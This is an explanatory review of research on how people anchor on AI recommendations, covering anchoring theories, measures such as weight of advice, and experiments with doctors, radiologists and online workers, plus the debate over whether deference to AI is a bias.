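# Anchoring on AI recommendations, and whether showing alternatives reduces it

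## What anchoring is and how it is measured when the advice comes from an AI

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward a value or answer they have already seen. Psychologists have documented it in price estimates, probability judgments, negotiations and court sentences, and researchers have also looked for it in people who get advice from AI systems at work. In a typical case, a doctor opens a patient's scan and sees an AI system's diagnosis already on the screen. She can overrule it, but because she read it before forming her own opinion, nobody, including her, can observe what she would have concluded from the scan alone.

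The diagnosis on her screen is an AI recommendation, meaning a single answer, score or action that an AI system gives to the person who makes the final decision. Designers could also show her alternatives, which are other answers, options or scenarios shown beside the recommendation or in place of it, hoping that she would weigh the case more freely. Whether alternatives should help depends on why anchoring happens, and testing whether they do requires measuring anchoring, which is difficult.

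### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

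Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this kind of result into a quantity that researchers can compare across questions. They first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor. They then gave other people anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that "low" and "high" meant the same thing for every question. The anchoring index that goes with their method is the gap between the two groups' median estimates, divided by the gap between the two anchors:

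anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Anchoring affects experts too. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment with trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. The judges read about a rape case in which the prosecutor, played by a computer science student, demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, an anchoring index of a little under 0.36, which is about the same as for the wheel.

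However, a shifted estimate does not always change the decision. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007) reports experiments in which doctors estimated the chance that a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, after seeing an irrelevant low or high number. Their estimates were 23 percent after the low number and 53 percent after the high one, yet the two groups chose the same treatments. When a study reports that an AI's risk score anchored doctors, it therefore matters whether the researchers measured the doctors' estimates or their treatment choices.

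### Two accounts of the mechanism

Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they are given, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. Suppose that, from what she knows about Africa, a participant finds any figure from 25 to 45 percent plausible. She stops at the first plausible value she reaches, which is 45 if she starts from 65 and 25 if she starts from 10.

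But this gives her no reason to move away from an anchor that already looks plausible, and Mussweiler and colleagues point out that plausible anchors have an effect too. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich concluded that people do adjust from anchors they generate themselves and know to be wrong, as when someone guesses the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water. They found no such adjustment from uncertain values that an outside source provides. An AI recommendation comes from outside and usually looks plausible, so their evidence suggests that adjustment is the weaker explanation for its effect.

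*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, by Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and two others (2017), presents a later version of the theory in which stopping early is sensible. Each further adjustment takes time, and at some point the likely gain in accuracy no longer justifies it. On this resource-rational account, people should adjust further when accuracy matters more to them or when the extra time matters less. The evidence on incentives reviewed in the paper partly fits this account. Financial incentives reliably increase adjustment from self-generated anchors, but with provided anchors they seem to help mainly when people know which direction to move.

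The evidence on time pressure is less favourable to the insufficient adjustment model. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies, with 898 people in all, that tested whether time pressure strengthens anchoring. In one of them, 368 people answered questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's original set. For example, they estimated how many member states the United Nations has after seeing 14 or 127 presented as another participant's "example answer". People under time pressure took about 4 seconds per answer, and the others took about 10. Both groups showed strong anchoring, and it was not significantly stronger in the group under time pressure. Pooled over the four studies, the effect of time pressure was a correlation of 0.02 (confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). Röseler and colleagues would discard the current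 model, but they still think some model of adjustment is the most promising way forward, perhaps one in which people move back and forth.

*Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (Strack and Mussweiler, 1997) sets out the rival account, selective accessibility. Someone asked whether the African share is above or below 65 percent first tests whether it might be 65. She recalls facts that fit that figure, such as that Africa is huge and has more countries than she can list. Those facts then come to mind most easily when she makes her own estimate, and they suggest a high number. If the anchor had been 10 percent, she would have searched her memory for different facts. On this account, the anchor affects her estimate mainly through the facts she recalls, and less through the number itself.

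Mussweiler and Strack tested this directly in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*. Participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were real words. They recognised words like "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster after the high price, and words like "VW" faster after the low one. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce the finding in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, and Röseler and colleagues count the theory as falsified.

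Neither theory was developed for AI advice, so their predictions about alternatives have to be worked out. If people adjust from a starting point, an alternative matters because of where it lies. If a 20 is shown beside the 65, a participant who starts from the 20 ends at 25 rather than 45, while one who still starts from the 65 ends at 45 as before. In the resource-rational version, effort also matters. An alternative should help if it makes further thought easier, for instance by supplying a candidate that the person would otherwise have had to think of. It could do harm if reading it uses up time she would have spent on the case.

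On the selective accessibility account, the effect of an alternative depends on what it brings to mind. A second number alone might do little, but a rival diagnosis presented with the symptoms that support it should do much more, because it gives the doctor evidence that the first diagnosis did not bring to mind. Experiments that ask people to consider the opposite are based on this reasoning. An alternative that rests on the same evidence as the recommendation should be nearly useless. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, derive a closely related prediction that an anchor should add nothing if the question already brings to mind the information the anchor would have.

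The anchoring effect is robust, but both explanations for it have been weakened. It would be unwise to predict from either one that a given screen design will work, so conclusions about showing alternatives have to rest mainly on the experiments that tested it.

### Weight of advice

Researchers who study advice usually rely on the judge-advisor design. A person (the judge) gives an initial judgment before seeing any advice, then sees the advice, then gives a final judgment. How far she moves is her weight of advice:

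weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20 percent, an AI system puts it at 60, and the doctor then settles on 40. She has moved 20 of a possible 40 points, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If she had moved away from the AI's estimate, to 10 percent, the weight would be −0.25.

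The measure is closely related to the anchoring index. If everybody forms a private estimate and then moves a fixed share of the way towards the number they see, the medians of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups will differ by that share of the distance between the anchors, so the index equals the weight. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved on average only about 30 percent of the way towards advice. Oddly, the rigged wheel had a slightly larger effect, with an index of 36 percent. One possible reason is that the judge-advisor design makes people commit to an answer first, which they can then hold on to, whereas the participants at the wheel had not committed to one.

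Rosbach and colleagues give 0.5 as the usual benchmark for a reasonable weight on well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. That makes sense when adviser and judge are about equally accurate, but a better adviser deserves more weight. They also cite a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with help from an AI and gave its advice an average weight of about 0.54. We can't determine from that average alone whether the practitioners relied on the AI too much, because it doesn't measure how good the AI was.

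The weight is undefined when the advice matches the initial judgment, for example when the doctor and the AI both say 60, because the denominator is zero. Analysts have to leave such cases out, although the AI may well have affected the doctor, for instance by making her more confident. When the advice is close to the initial judgment, a small change can produce a large weight. A doctor who starts at 59, sees 60 and ends at 62 gets a weight of 3. Many researchers deal with this by clipping every weight to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide how strong the anchoring was.

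Another formula stays within that range by design. It divides the distance a person moved from her initial judgment by the sum of that distance and the distance between her final judgment and the advice. But it doesn't distinguish moving toward the advice from moving away from it. If the doctor who starts at 20 and sees advice of 60 ends at 30, her score is 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. If she ends at 0 instead, her score is 20 / (20 + 60), which is also 0.25.

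### When the recommendation comes first

The doctor at the start of this section gave no initial judgment, so the formula can't be used. This is usual when software displays its output together with the case. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this situation. Participants see the facts and the AI's answer together and choose between two classes. The paper measures anchoring by how often they agree with the AI, especially on cases where it is wrong.

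Agreement is a cruder measure than weight of advice, because people often agree with a correct AI when they would have reached the same answer without it. Suppose that doctors working alone give the same answer as the system in 70 cases out of 100, and that doctors who see its recommendation do so in 82. Only the extra 12 can be due to the system's influence, and finding that difference requires a group that works alone. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, raises a further problem. Agreement looks the same whether a person starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little or decides to defer to the AI unless she sees a clear reason not to.

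It is also unclear how far the classic findings, which concern numbers that people produce freely, apply to choices of this kind. In experiments by Röseler and colleagues, anchoring effects disappeared in the two studies that replaced the typed number with a visual scale or a choice between two options. This is weak evidence, because one of those studies had only 60 participants. Still, much AI advice is a yes or no, and a researcher who calls agreement with such advice "anchoring" is extending the term by analogy.

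Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring in a way that doesn't require an initial judgment. They start from Bayes' rule, under which a rational person multiplies her starting odds by the strength of the evidence in the case and the strength of the AI's output. They then give each factor an exponent. An exponent of 1 on the AI's output gives it its proper weight, and anchoring means an exponent above 1, with less weight on the other factors. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds, her own reading of the scan favours "no clot" by 6 to 1, and the AI is four times as likely to output "clot" when there is one as when there isn't. With an exponent of 1, the odds of a clot are 4 to 6, and she rightly overrules the AI. With an exponent of 2, the odds are 16 to 6, and she accepts its answer.

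Applying this definition requires knowing the proper weight. Much of the dispute over whether following AI advice is a bias at all is about that weight, because an AI's recommendation usually contains some information about the case, unlike a wheel of fortune, which, as Collins observes, contains no information about Africa.

To recover a baseline, an experimenter can show different people different advice on the same case, chosen at random, and compute an anchoring index, or she can ask the same people twice, first without the advice and then with it. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then do so again after a two-week break with an AI's predictions in view. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate. But an expert's second look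 at the tissue and the AI's prediction both track the true percentage, so part of the prediction's weight may come from that second look rather than from the AI's influence.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

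Some researchers treat anchoring on an AI as part of automation bias. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who overlooks a tumour because the software raised no alarm has made an omission error, a form of automation bias, but had no value on the screen to anchor on. A doctor who distrusts the software and intends to disregard its estimate of 60 percent may still give an estimate closer to 60. Mussweiler and colleagues report that explicitly warning people about anchoring and the direction of its effect does not remove it. Anchoring is also a matter of degree, while the usual measure of automation bias counts only cases in which a person who was right on her own switches to the AI's wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7 percent for such switches among their pathologists, in line with the 6 to 11 percent reported for other medical fields.

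Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe outcomes rather than causes, and applying them requires knowing the correct answer. Under-reliance may come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. It may also come from a doctor's confidence in her own judgment, which can be justified even if she is wrong in a particular case. Anchoring occurs whether the AI is right or wrong, and it helps the doctor when it pulls her towards a correct answer.

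A drop in over-reliance is therefore not enough to show that a new display helps. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, each a choice between two answers. Doctors follow it in 76 of those 80 cases and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they get 76 + 8 = 84 cases right. A redesigned screen then makes them warier, and they follow the wrong advice only 8 times but the right advice only 68 times. Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but the doctors now get only 68 + 12 = 80 cases right. Collins finds the same kind of trade-off in the data of Rastogi and colleagues, where the conditions in which people followed fewer incorrect recommendations were also those in which they followed fewer correct ones.

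### What counts as an alternative

Researchers have tried several ways of showing alternatives. Scenarios describe other ways the situation could develop, or other assumptions under which the recommendation would change. A ranked list gives several answers, starting with the one the system rates highest. A prediction set replaces the single answer with a list of answers that are possible according to the model. A second opinion comes from another AI system or a person and may contradict the first. The most radical design gives no recommendation. The system presents the evidence for and against each competing hypothesis, such as three possible diagnoses, and the doctor chooses between them.

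These designs also make the measures harder to apply. Weight of advice is designed for one piece of advice. If the first opinion is 60 and the second is 30, a doctor who moves from 20 to 40 may have gone halfway towards the first or overshot the second, and only a model that estimates a separate weight for each opinion might distinguish the two. With a ranked list, researchers can count how often people pick the top entry. With a prediction set, they have to redefine over-reliance as choosing from the set when the right answer is not in it. When the system recommends nothing, researchers cannot measure agreement, so they can only compare people's accuracy with that of others who saw a recommendation or worked alone.

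## The view that a single AI recommendation anchors judgment

On this view, a person who sees an AI recommendation before deciding makes a judgment closer to it than the case justifies, even if she has professional training and is free to overrule it. If this is right, people's judgments should move with the recommendation when an experimenter changes it but not the case. Researchers have tested this with defendants' risk scores, breast imaging, chest X-rays and other cases, and the judgments usually did move.

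### Changing the score and nothing else

In two experiments published in 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Many US state courts use such programs when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. In the first experiment, 225 online workers read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which listed each defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. The workers gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether they would reoffend within two years. One group saw only the profiles, a second also saw the COMPAS score, and a third saw the profiles and the score with a warning, based on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's wording, that the score might overstate the risk of minority defendants.

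Showing the score made no significant difference to accuracy. Workers predicted correctly in 54.2 percent of cases without the score, 51.0 percent with it, and 53.5 percent with the score and the warning. COMPAS by itself was right in 65 percent of cases. The score may still have influenced workers' answers, because accuracy changes little when a score turns some wrong answers into right ones and about as many right answers into wrong ones.

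In the second experiment, Vaccaro and Waldo measured the influence directly by altering the scores for the same 40 defendants. One group saw each score lowered by 3 points and the other saw it raised by 3, within a scale from 0 to 10. People who saw the lowered scores rated risk at 3.88 on average (confidence interval 3.39 to 4.36), and people who saw the raised scores rated it at 5.96 (5.36 to 6.56). Since the displayed score was the only planned difference between the groups, it almost certainly caused the gap.

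The anchoring index averaged about 0.57 across the defendants, compared with 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the two versions of a score were 6 points apart in the middle of the scale but as little as 3 points apart at its ends. A gap of 2.08 points could therefore mean an index anywhere from 0.35 to 0.69.

These workers were not judges, but Vaccaro and Waldo expect judges to behave similarly, partly because in a 1987 experiment the asking price of a house influenced estate agents' valuations almost as much as students', with anchoring indexes of 0.41 and 0.48. They report how the altered scores affected people's risk ratings, but not whether the scores affected their yes-or-no predictions. The ratings could have changed without the predictions changing, just as the doctors in the pulmonary embolism experiments changed their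 estimates but not their treatments.

A shift towards the score is also not necessarily a mistake. The workers could not have known that anyone had altered the scores, and the real scores predicted reoffending better than the workers did. A worker who moved about halfway towards the score because she thought it was probably more accurate than her own judgment would have produced the same result.

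### Doctors who prescribe doses and estimate percentages

Doctors also move towards an AI's recommended dose when they prescribe. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 12 patients taken from real hospital records. For some patients, the doctor saw only the records. For others, the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with the five patient features that most influenced them. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

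When doctors saw the AI's recommendation, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from the doses chosen without it. Adding an explanation did not increase the difference, which was 85. When they saw other doctors' doses, the difference was 70, which was not statistically significant.

Nagendran and colleagues compared each condition with the no-advice condition but did not test the 90 against the 70, so their results don't establish that the AI was more persuasive than colleagues. The AI's doses also differed in size from the colleagues' doses, which may have left doctors different amounts of room to change their own. The measure also ignores direction. A dose 50 millilitres above the baseline and one 50 below it both count as a difference of 50, so ordinary variation between doctors inflates all of these figures.

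Doctors spent about as long on a case with the AI's doses (79 seconds) as without them (83 seconds), so they don't seem to have used the recommendation to save time. There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so we don't know whether the recommendation improved their prescriptions. The experiment is evidence that the AI influenced treatment choices, not just estimates, but it can't show that doctors over-relied on it.

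The 2026 pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had correct answers. Its 28 experts had an average reliance score of 0.51 on the formula that compares the distance moved with the distance left to the AI's prediction. About half of the AI's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The experts moved towards the poor predictions too, though less than towards the good ones.

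The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells from about 14 points to about 12. One method of reading tumour DNA needs at least 25 percent tumour cells, so it also matters which side of that mark an estimate falls on. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the mark, which corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

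The score of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence, because the formula counts any change between an expert's two estimates as reliance. Suppose an expert estimates 40 percent in the first round and the AI predicts 60. Two weeks later she looks at the tissue again and says 35, for reasons unrelated to the AI. She has moved away from the prediction, but the formula still gives her a score of 5 / (25 + 5) = 0.17.

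### Wrong advice on breast scans

The largest effects come from experiments that deliberately include wrong AI suggestions. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

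Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Even the most experienced group rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

The experiment had no readings without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap among inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions added about 30 points and wrong ones took away about 30. If they would have correctly rated only 30 percent of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions,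 perhaps because those were hard, the harm was about 10 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. It also describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Experiments with planted errors can show how much damage a wrong suggestion does, but how often that damage occurs depends on the real system's error rate.

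A new experiment found a smaller effect overall but a much larger difference between novices and more advanced trainees. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each case came with an estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation from the AI. In one version of each case the estimate agreed with the radiologists, and in the other it was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random.

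Residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 84.0 percent of cases with a correct estimate and 67.3 percent with a wrong one. Nearly all of the difference came from the ten early-stage residents, whose accuracy fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent. The ten advanced residents' accuracy went from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. The early-stage residents' accuracy fell most on malignant cases, where the stakes were highest. They chose correctly in 23 of 25 such cases with a correct estimate and 12 of 25 with a wrong one that understated the risk.

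This design is better than that of Dratsch and colleagues because the same cases appeared with right and wrong advice, so case difficulty can't explain the gap. But it shares the other weakness, since no resident worked without an AI estimate. The residents also read descriptions instead of viewing images, so they had no image to check the AI's estimate against.

Two other experiments did include unassisted readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for bulges in the arteries. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. The study had few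 readers, but because it compared assisted and unassisted readings of the same scans, the drop among inexperienced readers measures only the harm from the AI's false marks.

The second experiment concerned cancers that the AI failed to mark. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes settled less often and for less time on these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report. Missing a cancer the AI didn't mark is an omission error rather than a clear case of anchoring, but it suggests that AI output can do harm by reducing how hard people search.

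### Physicians who could see that the AI was wrong

In the experiments so far, people judged each recommendation on the spot and never learned whether it was right. Perhaps doctors would stop following a bad system once they saw its results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with physicians who treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

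The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment, with 105 physicians, patients in both groups had a 70 percent chance of recovery with the drug and a 20 percent chance without it. But the physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other.

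The physicians therefore rated the drug almost exactly right for the "barely sensitive" patients but overrated it for the others. Their treatment decisions did more damage, because each physician left about 13 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, which at these recovery rates meant six or seven fewer recoveries.

Following the labels also produced evidence that seemed to support them. Because the physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, they would have seen about 19 recoveries in that group and 14 in the other. Someone who compared only those totals would conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, they had to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

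That can't be the whole explanation, because the second experiment removed the difference in totals. In that experiment the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered whether they received it or not. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other, and they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 when the correct answer was 0. They were wrong about both the AI's classification and the drug. Their belief in the drug may owe little to the AI, since Vinas and colleagues point out that people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels explain the difference of about 20 points between the two effectiveness ratings.

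### What experience, time pressure and the label "AI" change

Experience offers some protection, but how much varies widely between studies. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists still got most of the misleading cases wrong, and experience did not halve the number of errors. Experience does seem to have removed the effect among the advanced breast-imaging residents and the very experienced aneurysm readers. Among pathologists, each step up a four-step scale of experience lowered the reliance score by only 0.06. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear relation between years of practice and how closely intensive-care doctors followed the AI.

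One possible explanation is that experience helps only when it lets a person see that the AI is wrong. An experienced reader can recognise a harmless feature of an artery that the AI has marked as an aneurysm. But a doctor can't learn the correct dose for a patient with sepsis from experience if specialists disagree about it. The results of Vinas and colleagues also fit this explanation. The disease in their experiment was made up, so the physicians' training couldn't have covered it, and the physicians behaved much like the members of the public in an earlier version of the experiment.

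Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its recommendations. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them could consult a language model whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who could consult the unaltered model. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

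Time pressure seems to increase reliance on an AI, although the evidence is thinner. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown ran during half of the estimates. Reliance scores averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Experts switched from a right to a wrong classification 19 times in 280 estimates in each condition, but in those cases their estimates were 28 points from the truth under time pressure and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues note that Rastogi and colleagues also found people less able to move away from an AI's answer when they had less time.

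Röseler and colleagues found that time pressure had practically no effect on anchoring with ordinary numbers, which is a slight problem for the anchoring view. If pathologists in a hurry rely more on an AI, they may be doing so deliberately, because they know that ten seconds isn't enough for a careful estimate. Or hurried estimates may simply vary more, which would raise the reliance score even if the AI had no extra influence.

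Advice appears to have much the same effect whether people think it comes from an AI or from a person. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was accurate for six and inaccurate for two. Human experts had produced all of the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

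Radiologists did about 40 percent better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38 percent better. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Among the radiologists, 28 percent gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was inaccurate, and another 28 percent rejected it both times. Among the other physicians, 42 percent were wrong both times and 17 percent rejected the inaccurate advice both times.

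The difference between the effects of accurate and inaccurate advice was especially large for abnormalities in places that readers tend to overlook, such as behind the heart. A reader who doesn't think to look there needs accurate advice to find the abnormality, and inaccurate advice gives her a reason to stop looking.

These results cast doubt on whether the anchoring has much to do with AI in particular. They also suggest a limit to what designers could achieve by changing how the software is introduced to users. If a wrong diagnosis from a colleague does as much harm as one from a machine, telling doctors to be wary of machines addresses only part of the problem.

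### Anchoring or deliberate deference

None of these experiments establishes how people reasoned. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have anchored physicians to a diagnosis and led them to look for features that fitted it. This explanation is close to the selective accessibility account, but they did not test it. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they observed what doctors prescribed but have no detailed insight into how the doctors decided. Vinas and colleagues concede that physicians facing an unknown disease may have had good reason to defer to a classification system, but argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the physicians' opinion of the drug.

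Several results suggest that people were not deferring to the AI deliberately, because if they were, those who trusted it more should have followed it more. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment thought less of the advice when it was labelled as coming from AI, but it affected their diagnoses just as much. Among the intensive-care doctors, attitude to AI was not significantly related to how closely they followed the doses it recommended. Physicians who rated the classification system as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely when treating patients.

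This is the best evidence in these studies that something besides considered trust moves people towards an AI's answer, but all of it relies on what people said about their own attitudes. Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' opinions of the AI's explanations did not predict whether they followed the accompanying recommendations, and the researchers doubt that such self-reports are a good guide to behaviour.

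The breast-imaging experiment fits deference better than anchoring. Advanced residents gave the wrong risk estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5 and mostly chose the right next step anyway. Early-stage residents gave them a 3 and often followed them. It seems that residents followed the estimates they believed, and that the early-stage residents' mistake was believing the wrong ones. If so, the remedy would be to help them recognise bad estimates. Reducing the influence of all estimates would also reduce the benefit they get from good ones.

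An experimenter could separate the two explanations more directly by showing some people a risk score that they know to be random, as the number on the wheel appeared to be. If they still moved towards the score, deference could not explain the shift. None of these experiments included such a group. Vaccaro and Waldo's workers may have moved towards the altered scores because of anchoring, or because they chose to trust a program that, with its original scores, was better at the task than they were.

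## The view that following AI advice is mostly reasonable

Critics of the anchoring view accept that people move towards an AI's answer but deny that this is in itself a bias, since people should change their minds when they receive useful information. Collins compares it to making an offer for a four-bedroom house, where it is sensible to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjust for the extra bedroom. He regards anchoring as a rule of thumb that can backfire in some settings, and he thinks people stray too far from AI advice more often than they stay too close to it.

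### When it pays to defer

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right 65 percent of the time. An AI answers the same questions, and its errors are independent of hers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the AI is 85 percent accurate, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

0.85 × 0.35 / (0.85 × 0.35 + 0.15 × 0.65) = 0.2975 / 0.395 ≈ 75 percent

If the AI is 60 percent accurate, the chance is

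0.60 × 0.35 / (0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65) = 0.21 / 0.47 ≈ 45 percent

If she defers to the AI whenever they disagree, her accuracy rises from 65 to 85 percent with the better AI and falls from 65 to 60 percent with the worse one. An observer therefore can't judge whether her deference is reasonable without knowing how accurate the AI is and what she has reason to believe about its accuracy.

Deferring to the better AI helps her even if their errors are not independent. If they tend to fail on the same hard questions, they disagree less often, but the AI is right in an even larger share of the disagreements. Suppose they are both wrong on the same 10 questions in 100, instead of the 5 or so that independence implies. They then disagree on 30 questions, and the AI is right on 25 of them, or 83 percent.

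She can do better than always accepting the AI's answer if she knows which questions she is good at. If her errors and the AI's are independent, she should keep her answer whenever she is more likely than the AI to be right on that question. Suppose she recognises a kind of question that she gets right 95 percent of the time, while the better AI is right 85 percent of the time. Her odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the AI's are 17 to 3, so when they disagree, she is more than three times as likely to be right.

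### Predicting whether students would pass

The two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues are a good test case because the researchers told participants that the AI was much more accurate than it was. In the first, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each one, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. The workers practised on 15 students, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases for which this was true. But the AI was 66.5 percent accurate on the full set of students from which the researchers drew the test cases.

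The test had 36 students, and this time the AI's prediction appeared together with the facts. For eight of the students, the researchers flipped a correct prediction. That left 21 of the 36 displayed predictions correct, or 58.3 percent. Without the flips, 29 would have been correct, or 81 percent, which is close to the figure the workers had heard.

Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, and the limit changed after every nine students. Workers rejected 48 percent of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that more time reduces anchoring, in line with the resource-rational account.

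Collins is reluctant to call people biased for relying on information that was designed to deceive them. The workers had heard that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had seen it perform that well in practice. They had good reason to think that, as in the example above, the AI would be right in 75 percent of disagreements, when it was actually right in fewer than half. He treats the stated accuracy as a prior, a starting belief that a few odd predictions should not shift much, just as two heads in a row should barely change someone's belief that a coin is fair. The same objection applies to the mammography experiment, in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones.

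He also finds the statistical evidence weak. The paper reports a single test of the effect of time, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero. The researchers did not preregister the analysis or publish the data. Each worker saw only two flipped predictions under each time limit, so each of the two percentages comes from 94 decisions. Larger preregistered studies by Röseler and colleagues found practically no effect of time pressure on ordinary anchoring, which is another reason for caution.

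Rastogi and colleagues answer the charge of deception by pointing out that real systems also perform worse than advertised on cases unlike those they were trained on, so misplaced trust is realistic. That makes the experiment relevant to practice, but it doesn't show that the workers were biased. If nobody has told doctors that their hospital's software has become less accurate, they lack information.

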